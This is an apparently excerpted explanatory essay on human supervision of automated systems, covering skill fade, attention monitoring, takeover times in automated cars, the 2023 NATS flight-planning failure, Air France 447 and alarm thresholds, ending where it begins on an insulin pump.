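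The people in the vigilance experiments overlooked something, which psychologists call an omission error. The Tornado crew were paying attention but followed a wrong recommendation, which is a commission error. Bainbridge described a similar problem when she wrote that a person can't properly check a computer that decides faster and uses more information.

Training was only one of the causes. The Defense Science Board also blamed weak communications and equipment that did a poor job of identifying friendly aircraft. MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone." The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require new software and displays as well as training. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the central cause was how the Pentagon bought the software, with too little contact between the contractors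 who wrote it and the soldiers who used it.

These explanations are compatible. A better-trained crew might have questioned whether the object was moving like a missile, but only if the display showed them enough to tell. The two incidents can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Skills without practice

Airline pilots have supervised automation for longer than people in most other professions. *Rethinking the Human-Autonomy Architecture* (Volpe Center, 2017) summarizes a talk in which Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, said that a pilot flies by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. A long-haul pilot who makes six flights a month and shares the flying equally with a colleague would therefore fly by hand for 6 to 21 minutes a month.

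In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, gradually taking away the automation. The pilots mostly retained their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. Many struggled to track the aircraft's position without a map display, decide what to do next on the route, or recognize that an instrument had failed. Those who reported letting their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

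A larger study was less reassuring about handling skills. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a simulated approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The researchers compared different groups instead of following the same pilots over time, so differences other than practice may explain part of the gap. Still, both studies support Bainbridge's point that monitoring doesn't maintain the skills a pilot needs to take over. They also suggest that practicing only at the controls would not cover the skills Casner's pilots had lost most.

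A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors' skills can fade within months. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centers in Poland introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

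| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points is large, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

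But the study was observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, for example, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this if it outweighed the tool's help, but so could busier clinics or a change in the patients.

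The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or just the habit of searching actively. A doctor used to having the screen marked may search less actively when the marks are missing, and might recover within a week of working without them. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, test all of them without it at intervals, and then see whether those who had used it recover after they stop. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to monitor doctors' detection rates without AI, but it isn't yet a good estimate of how much skill doctors lose by using it.

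### Cameras that watch the supervisor

Carmakers have mostly tried to deal with inattention by monitoring the driver. Some cars have sensors that check for hands on the steering wheel, and others have cameras that raise an alert if the driver looks away for more than a few seconds or her eyelids droop (Barshi, 2024, *In, On, and Out of the Loop*).

People adapt to systems that monitor their attention. In a study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for about 12,000 miles. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and learned to respond quickly enough to keep the warnings from escalating. That car mainly checked for force on the steering wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes makes it harder to avoid warnings while looking away from the road, but it can't detect when a driver is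 daydreaming with her eyes on the road.

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that many drivers in crashes involving Autopilot had not been watching well enough. It could estimate when the hazard became visible in 109 frontal crashes, and in 59 of these an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. Crash reports don't include the errors that drivers caught, so nobody can use them to calculate a detection rate or compare monitoring systems.

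Reporting from 2026 adds warnings and stories but not that missing number. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* quotes Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests cars, as expecting Tesla's newer system to eventually make a mistake, perhaps after 500 or 1,000 miles. A commuter who drives 30 miles a day might then see one every two to five weeks. She could stop expecting mistakes that rare, even though they would still happen often enough to be dangerous.

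The same article describes the crash of Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used the system for years. Wrongly believing the system was on, he bent down to pick up his phone, and his car drifted into oncoming traffic. He had become used to looking away and did so even when the system was off. Attention monitoring that works only while the automation is on would not protect a driver in his position.

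Immanuel Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, thinks manufacturers are unlikely to put such cameras into air traffic control equipment. A camera would also be less informative there, because drivers usually need to look at the road ahead, while a controller can look at the right screen and still be considering the wrong pair of aircraft.

### Failures planted in training

If people stop checking an automatic system because it never fails, trainers can deliberately expose them to failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they had to exclude. The students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail.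 During training, half of them also saw it miss two out of ten faults.

In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard a warning, 80 percent failed to notice the fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the rates were similar, at 22 and 18 percent, presumably because the students who had only heard a warning had learned from the first miss.

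But the training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid correctly raised an alarm but named the wrong fault. About three-quarters of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of those who did so had looked at all the readings needed to prove the aid wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms.

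The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats missed alarms and wrongly accepted advice as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central role. The students' behavior suggests that trainers still have to address them separately. A Patriot crew that had practiced spotting missiles the system overlooked might be no better at rejecting a false classification. The students were beginners working for 100 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a real job.

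Planting failures in live work is riskier. Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Airport security partly avoids this problem by sometimes inserting the image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then telling the screener that it was a test. Screeners see weapons more often this way, and the machine remains just as reliable.

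### Practice and displays

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time in a simulator if that was impractical. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. The studies of pilots suggest this should help, but they measured performance in a simulator and can't show how many accidents it would prevent. Pilots are also likely to practice in good weather and light traffic, when flying by hand is easiest.

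Simulators can reproduce bad conditions, but pilots usually know what is coming. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure, sometimes in the form familiar from training and sometimes as a surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions consistently well, but several responded late or wrongly when the same emergency was unexpected. Trainers can therefore make the same simulator hours more useful by varying the emergencies and not announcing them. Nobody can rehearse the specific response to an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

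Better displays make failures easier to notice. Barshi wants machines to signal mode changes clearly and to show when something is preventing a change that the supervisor expects. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of hiding a growing fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot of Norman's 747 did. For controllers whose tools fall short, Barshi recommends good training and "proper paranoia," a constant readiness for the machine to do something unexpected. The training is sensible, but the vigilance experiments give little reason to expect that people can stay that alert through years of uneventful shifts.

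Bainbridge suspected that operators would learn less about a plant from a screen that made everything easy to take in, because they would have to think less. Operators who depend on such a screen would also struggle if it failed along with the computer, so she favored a separate, directly wired display for the most important readings.

All of these remedies depend on operators having time to use what they notice and remember. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought an automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

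## Is there enough time to take over?

A controller may notice a failure at once, remember exactly how to deal with it, and still be too late. In 1998, the National Research Council compared the time a controller has with the time she needs:

safety margin = time available − recovery time

If the supervisor needs more time to take over than she has, she can't prevent the harm, however good she is at her job. The Council argued that automation could both reduce the time she has and increase the time she needs.

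Automation may leave the controller less time to take over, because one reason for buying it is to fit more aircraft into the same airspace. Aircraft that fly closer together reach each other sooner after a failure, and the controller has fewer empty places to send them. The controller may also need longer to recover after losing awareness and practice. The traffic may be harder to follow too, since automation lets aircraft leave the standard routes for paths that suit each flight and change from day to day.

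Suppose two aircraft are flying toward each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, so the gap closes by 16 nautical miles a minute. They are 53 miles apart when the system that should have separated them fails. They will reach the minimum separation of five miles in three minutes. The controller needs 30 seconds to notice the failure, 30 to decide what to do and 15 to instruct a pilot, and the aircraft then takes 45 seconds to climb 1,000 feet. These steps take two minutes in total, which leaves a margin of 60 seconds.

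Now suppose that more automation has made the traffic denser, and the two aircraft are only 37 miles apart when the failure occurs. The controller, who does less of the work than before, takes 45 seconds to notice and 60 seconds to decide.

| Situation | Time available | Recovery time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 180 s | 120 s | 60 s |
| Denser traffic only | 120 s | 120 s | 0 s |
| Slower recovery only | 180 s | 165 s | 15 s |
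| Both | 120 s | 165 s | −45 s |

Either change alone leaves her just enough time. With both changes, the aircraft meet 26 seconds before the climb is complete, when one of them has gained only about 400 feet.

These figures are invented, and the Council had no measured ones either. It drew one curve showing recovery time rising with automation and another showing available time falling, and called the first "plausible, but hypothetical." It also saw ways for automation to widen the margin between the two. A tool that spreads out bunched traffic can raise capacity without making any part of the sky more crowded. A display of predicted paths may improve a controller's awareness, and a lighter workload may leave her more attention for the traffic. The model is therefore more useful to designers for deciding what to measure than for predicting the result.

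The time available also depends on the kind of failure and when it happens. A power cut is easy to notice but gives no warning. A radar that slowly loses resolution leaves plenty of time to respond, but controllers may not notice the problem soon enough to use it. A radar failure may be harmless at three in the morning but dangerous in the evening rush. Shorrock and Straeter (2004) described the same time pressure on controllers in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report for the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol. They proposed a method for predicting how people would recover from a particular fault, and suggested checking its predictions in simulators or real operations.

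### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers have timed handovers most often in cars. They usually measure takeover time, from the takeover request, or the event that calls for action, to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

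Much of that range reflects how rushed people were. In one study, drivers who saw a red stop sign braked after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds. The second group probably could have acted much sooner but had no reason to. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how long people think they have, which complicates the Council's subtraction. An earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in studies that gave drivers three seconds, and 3.04 seconds in studies that gave them seven. The four extra seconds added only about two seconds to the margin, although this is a rough comparison between different experiments.

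Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. On real roads, drivers may go months between takeover requests, so averages that include practiced volunteers probably understate how long they would take.

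Heavy traffic can make drivers slower to take back control as well as reduce the time they have to do it, even if their skill and attention are unchanged. In a 2016 experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Not all experiments have found that traffic slows drivers' takeovers.

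### The slowest drivers

The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long the people most likely to crash will take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that the 129 studies reported mean times, so some individuals could have taken much longer. They described collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. Suppose they follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If the median is 3 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.6, the average is about 3.6 seconds. About 8 percent of takeovers would take more than 7 seconds, and about 2 percent, or more than 20,000 in a million, would take more than 10.

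In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied ordinary handovers, such as leaving a motorway, rather than emergencies. Twenty-six people in a simulator either watched the automation or read a newspaper until the car signaled them to take over. They took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to do so at a simulated 70 miles per hour, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed travels about 60 meters in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

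The slowest person took 25.7 seconds and might have been faster in an emergency, but drivers don't always know that a request is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that manufacturers and policymakers should allow for variation between people, and in the same person from one occasion to the next, instead of designing for the average.

Early figures from real roads look more encouraging. Francesca Favarò and colleagues reported 1,143 takeovers in manufacturers' trials of automated cars, and the average time was 1.14 seconds. But those cars had test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble, so the figure may not apply to a commuter who is allowed to read.

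### From the first touch to steady control

A driver can have her hands on the wheel before she understands why she needs to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and noted evidence that the time drivers need to get physically ready varies little between situations. Returning the hands to the wheel may be largely a reflex, unlike understanding the road.

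How soon drivers react and how well they then handle the car can also depend on different things. In an experiment with 57 drivers, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, had a simulated car request a takeover seven seconds before it would hit a crash ahead. Drivers with better situation awareness reacted sooner. How well they then handled the car depended more on their spare capacity, the gap between what they could manage and what the situation demanded. Part of the evidence came from the drivers' own ratings after each takeover, which may have reflected how well it had just gone. Still, testing only how soon drivers reacted would have missed much of what affected the outcome.

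*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from a driver's first touch of the controls until the driver was clear of the hazard. The 38 drivers took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. Talking or doing a memory task beforehand made no reliable difference to these times. They are several times longer than the usual takeover time, which ends at the first touch of the controls, and must be added to it. A long maneuver isn't necessarily dangerous, since a driver with plenty of room may brake gently to a stop.

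The best evidence from ordinary driving concerns Level 2 cars, whose drivers are already supposed to be watching the road. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) reviewed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another. In 2,031 of them, the car was still gaining on the one in front when the automation switched off. They measured danger by the time to collision, which is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5 percent of those 2,031 takeovers, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

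The reason is partly mechanical. Suppose the gap is 20 meters and is closing at 5 meters per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. It starts to rise only when the driver is slowing more sharply than the car in front by at least

5²/20 = 1.25 meters per second squared

In cases that involved braking, the average time to collision kept falling until about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off, so the danger grew even while the driver's foot was on the brake. Among all the cases in which the gap was closing, half were resolved within about 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

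These drivers often stepped in because a situation was getting worse, so the figures don't show that taking over caused the danger. They do show that measurement should continue after automatic control ends. The quickest response can even be the wrong one, because a driver who brakes hard without checking her mirror may be hit from behind.

In their review, Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and then add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, researchers recommended an average of six seconds more than the takeover time. Drivers do need time for more than their first response, but the six seconds isn't a measured requirement, because each research team could recommend only from the times it had chosen to test, and the teams judged success differently. More time isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false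 alarm when nothing on the road seems to be wrong.

### Ten seconds or three days

Designers and regulators can choose how much time to give people, and their choices vary widely. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 cars in many countries. After a takeover request, the car must keep driving, normally for at least ten seconds, before it begins its stopping maneuver. It must make the request more insistent within the first four seconds. If there is a known limit ahead, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds.

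A car moving at 130 kilometers per hour travels about 360 meters in ten seconds. Most drivers in the experiments would have touched the controls by then, but the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers would not. The car can then stop by itself, so a late response usually causes inconvenience rather than casualties. The rule offers less protection when a driver responds promptly but badly, because the car can't check what she has understood. A severe fault is another exception, because the car may then start to stop immediately.

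Nuclear engineers allow people much longer. The ten-minute rule that the National Research Council described in 1997 is now one of the shorter allowances. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic systems alone to deal with faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep itself cool for 72 hours after an accident without operators or outside power. Valves open when they lose power, water flows from tanks by gravity, and heat escapes through the steel wall of the containment building. After three days, someone has to arrange more water.

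A reactor can be built with enough water in a tank to keep it safely cool for three days. A car has no equivalent, but it can be designed to stop completely within seconds. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at roughly half a percent of full power after a day. Its operators may also have hundreds of alarms to interpret, and a wrong guess could do great harm.

Operators can act too soon even when they have enough time. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, which gave the operators time. Within about five minutes, however, the operators had cut the flow because they mistakenly believed that the system held too much water. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

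### Britain's flight-planning failure of 2023

The British air traffic company NATS had hours to deal with a failure on August 28, 2023, but ran out of time. Before a flight crosses the United Kingdom, a NATS computer extracts the British part of the route from the flight plan and passes it to the system that controllers use. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the failure.

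That morning, the computer received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It looked for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and chose the waypoint DVL. On this part of the route, DVL meant Deauville in France, but the airline's original plan also used DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The computer matched the two, so the flight seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The software treated the result as corrupt data and disconnected the computer to keep the data from reaching controllers.

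The backup then took over. It ran the same software on the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both computers were out of action about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. The backup, which NATS had installed to cope with broken hardware, gave no protection against a mistake that both computers shared.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:32 | Both computers stop, and staff start entering plans by hand |
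| 8:59 | The engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 9:06 | The engineer contacts a specialist, who is on call at home |
| 11:00 | The first limit on flights takes effect, at 360 an hour |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 12:32 | The stored flight data run out |
| 12:39 | Engineers speak to the software's manufacturer |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells them how to isolate the faulty plan |
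| 13:00 | The limit on flights falls to 30 an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last limits end |

Staff could not enter flight plans by hand fast enough to replace the computers. The computers handled 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour and about 900 at the peak, while staff could enter about 60 an hour. At that rate, 800 plans would have taken more than 13 hours to enter. Automatic processing was out for 5 hours and 55 minutes, and with 800 plans arriving each hour, the backlog would have reached almost 4,400. NATS avoided a backlog of that size by keeping aircraft on the ground, and its staff concentrated on updating the plans of flights already in the air.

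NATS had seven terminals for manual entry at its main center, and each could handle a plan about every seven minutes, or about 60 an hour in total. Matching the automatic system's 800 an hour, about 13 times as many, would take about 93 terminals at the same pace, so even staff who were ready, willing and well trained couldn't take over the whole job. NATS estimated that reaching even 80 percent of the automatic capacity would require about 200 more staff around the clock for the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year, and would introduce more errors. The review accepted that this wasn't worth doing.

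The Council's model fits the failure well. When the computers stopped, controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which was nominally the time available. NATS thought the useful time was closer to two hours, because flights keep changing and staff can't update so many plans by hand. Recovery took almost six hours, so the margin was about minus two hours based on the stored data and minus four based on NATS's estimate.

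The failure was noticed almost immediately, but about three-quarters of the recovery time was spent understanding it. Restarting the computers didn't help because another system still had the faulty plan at the front of its queue and sent it again whenever the connection returned. The engineers at NATS knew each system well but not how the two interacted. The manufacturer knew this, and estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of hearing from them. By then more than four hours had passed, partly because the engineers had followed a procedure of going through each level of support in turn.

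No safety incidents were reported as a direct result of the failure, because NATS could limit departures. Limiting departures is the closest thing air traffic has to a safe state, but it is expensive. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including about 300,000 whose flights were canceled, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. NATS estimated that having specialists on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. According to the review, that might be too much, but there is a case for it in busy periods. Calling the manufacturer sooner would be an easier improvement.

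The best remedy was to avoid the handover. In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software would have set the faulty plan aside for a person to sort out by hand and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer left out the check that made this possible when it rewrote the software in 2021.

### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France flight 447 responded to a handover almost immediately but never regained control of the plane. On the night of June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the computers received conflicting readings. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode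 without their usual protection against stalling.

About a second later, one of the copilots said that he had the controls, which was a very fast takeover by the usual measure. The aircraft was flying normally, and it would have kept doing so if he had held its attitude and thrust roughly steady while the ice cleared, which took about a minute at most.

Instead, the pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed, and at 2:10:51 a stall warning began and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose, but he mostly kept it raised. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

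The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Raising the nose silenced it again. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people on board.

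The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and the impact, but the useful time was much shorter. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the pilot's commands had taken the aircraft outside its safe flying limits in less than a minute. They thought that by the time the captain returned, only a very determined crew that understood the situation well might have regained control.

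The investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. An automatic system that kept control for another minute could have prevented the accident, because the ice would have cleared before the pilots had to act. But once the aircraft was falling, another minute would probably not have helped the pilots, because they misunderstood what was happening. Lack of practice contributed, since the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The cockpit design also contributed, because it included no direct display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Such a display could have shown the pilots that the aircraft was stalled even while the warning was silent, and the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring one.

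## Who decides when control changes hands?

On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed, a condition that engineers had written into its software years earlier. The pilots did not choose the moment of the handover. Control can also change hands when the machine signals that it needs help or when the person decides to step in, and each of these three triggers can fail differently.

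### Requests, interventions and preset conditions

A takeover request works only if the machine detects that it is nearing its limit while a person still has time to act, and the person notices and understands the signal. In 1994 an ATR-72, a twin-propeller airliner, flew into icing conditions on its way to Chicago. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) recount in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* that the crew could see ice on the wings but did not know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged and the aircraft rolled sharply. The surprised crew could not regain control, and all 68 people on board died. The running commentary that Norman wanted from automatic systems could have warned them earlier.

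To intervene, the supervisor needs enough information to see that something is wrong, a control that works quickly, and good reason to think stepping in will help. She also has to know that she has intervened. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami were busy with a faulty landing-gear light when one of them accidentally switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. Nobody noticed, and the aircraft slowly descended into the Everglades. In a similar incident off Florida two decades later, the automatic throttle of an Airbus A300 disengaged and a green indicator turned amber. The pilots thought the throttle was still controlling their speed until the aircraft had slowed by almost 40 knots and stalled.

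A preset condition has to be measurable and match the situations in which control should change hands. It can transfer control from the person to the machine or back. Some combat aircraft, for example, warn the pilot to pull up when they are about to hit the ground, then pull up automatically if the pilot doesn't respond. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, compares the possible conditions in his chapter *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (2003). Conditions based on events, such as an engine failure, are the easiest to program but barely reflect how busy a particular person is. Measurements of the person, such as heart rate, reflect this better but may detect overload only after it has begun. A model that predicts overload avoids the delay if it fits the person, but good models are hard to build.

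Experiments that Inagaki reviews give mixed results on whether people should decide for themselves when to use the machine. In one from 1991, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to automate another task. But people may have little attention left to ask for help when they most need it. In 1993, Harris and colleagues found that tired people were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to. In 1994, they found that people's own choices might work less well than the computer's when workload could jump suddenly.

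### Too early to justify, too late to help

In the 1990s, American aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong, which was called management by exception. In 1999, Dekker and Woods reported in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* what happened when professionals tried out this role.

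The researchers brought together an airline pilot, a flight dispatcher (who helps an airline plan and follow its flights), and four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. They gave the group maps, a still picture of a future radar screen, and invented pages from a future handbook for controllers. Then they introduced a problem and asked the group to solve it together under the new rules, with no time limit.

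In the incident that Dekker and Woods describe most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft loses its radio. Its altitude reports also fail, just after its crew has reported starting a climb. The aircraft was last known to be at 33,000 feet but could now be at 37,000. It is heading for its airline's home base, and the group could not agree whether the crew would continue there or land somewhere closer.

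One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that a controller would suddenly have to direct all the rush-hour traffic, which one called "a mad scramble." Someone then suggested leaving the pilots in charge but having them announce every maneuver in advance. A colleague replied that he could not follow all those announcements during an emergency. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft also seemed dangerous, because nobody could tell what the uncontrolled ones behind them would do. The group considered broadcasting a warning but did not know what to warn pilots to expect. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the pilots could probably see the silent aircraft better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

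Dekker and Woods concluded that the timing of a controller's intervention limits what she can do. If she acts early, she doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many of them. That adds to her work, delays traffic and annoys pilots who can see no reason for it. If she waits until the danger is clear, she has time to direct only a few aircraft, and she has to give them detailed instructions while others nearby are still choosing their own paths. The group met the same dilemma when it discussed other incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

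Experience might not teach controllers when to intervene. If a controller intervenes early and nothing happens, she can't tell whether she prevented a conflict or interfered for no reason. Dekker and Woods suspected that controllers would gradually wait longer until a close call frightened them into intervening early again.

The study involved one small group that had only just learned the rules, so it can't show how often controllers would choose badly in real traffic. Four people may also argue over a decision that one person would simply make. But the group was under no time pressure, so that can't explain its difficulty. A controller with two minutes to decide would have the same poor options and less time to consider them.

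### Anomalies and exceptions

Part of the trouble, according to Dekker and Woods, is that planners had confused anomalies with exceptions. An anomaly is a departure from what should be happening in the process itself. An exception is a judgment that whoever is in charge of the process isn't handling a situation well, or won't be able to as it develops.

A computer can detect an anomaly, but an anomaly does not always give a person a reason to step in. When two aircraft are on course to pass within three miles of each other, the controller has no reason to intervene if one pilot has already begun a suitable turn. She does have a reason if each pilot expects the other to turn, although the distances on her screen may be exactly the same. Similarly, the owner of a washing machine with an uneven load has a reason to get involved only if the machine keeps trying and failing to spread it out.

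Computers are much better at detecting anomalies than at judging how well somebody is coping with one. A system that raises an alarm at every anomaly therefore leaves the controller to work out which are exceptions. Dekker and Woods also objected that such alarms abruptly shift all the work from the machine to the person. Like Norman, they wanted the machine to report growing difficulty, so that the supervisor could look into the problem and perhaps make a small correction. In one of their exercises, controllers suggested telling aircraft which airspace to avoid, which took less work than steering each one around it.

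### Why good detectors give mostly false alarms

With an alarm, whoever sets the threshold makes part of the supervisor's decision about when to step in. Imagine a good detector that gives every situation a danger score. Safe situations score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 4, and both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2, the detector correctly classifies almost 98 percent of dangerous situations and the same share of safe ones.

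Now suppose that only one situation in 10,000 is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(danger | alarm) = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *h* is the share of dangerous situations that set off the alarm, and *f* is the share of safe ones that do. With the threshold at 3, *h* is 0.841 and *f* is 0.00135, so the probability is

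0.0000841 / (0.0000841 + 0.00135) = 0.059

About one alarm in 17 is genuine. The table gives the results of a million checks, 100 of which involve real danger.

| Threshold | Dangers caught | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | about 22,700 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 84 | about 1,350 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 50 | about 30 | 61% |

All of these settings have drawbacks. A supervisor who gets more than 200 false alarms for every real one will probably stop taking them seriously, but the setting with few enough false alarms for her to believe them misses half of the dangers. The designer can also have the computer collect more data before it sounds an alarm. This makes each alarm more accurate, because the computer doesn't have to predict as far ahead, but it leaves the supervisor less time to take back control.

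Designers have usually set the alarm threshold to maximize the detector's own performance. Robert Sorkin and David Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this is generally not the best setting for the detector and the person together, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the person responds to alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* warns of a "cry-wolf effect," in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the machine's advice.

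Air traffic controllers may resist this effect better than most people. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues published an analysis of 495 conflict alerts from American en-route centers. About 45 percent were false, but controllers at centers with more false alerts did not respond more slowly or ignore more of the genuine ones. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they could check an alert at a glance. Someone who looked only when the alarm sounded would find it harder to tell a false alert from a real one.

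### The pump that kept handing back control

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, but too much can make them lose consciousness. In 2016 the American regulator approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial pump that could adjust the background supply of insulin automatically. It set the dose every few minutes from a glucose sensor reading. The user still had to enter meals and check the sensor against fingertip blood tests.

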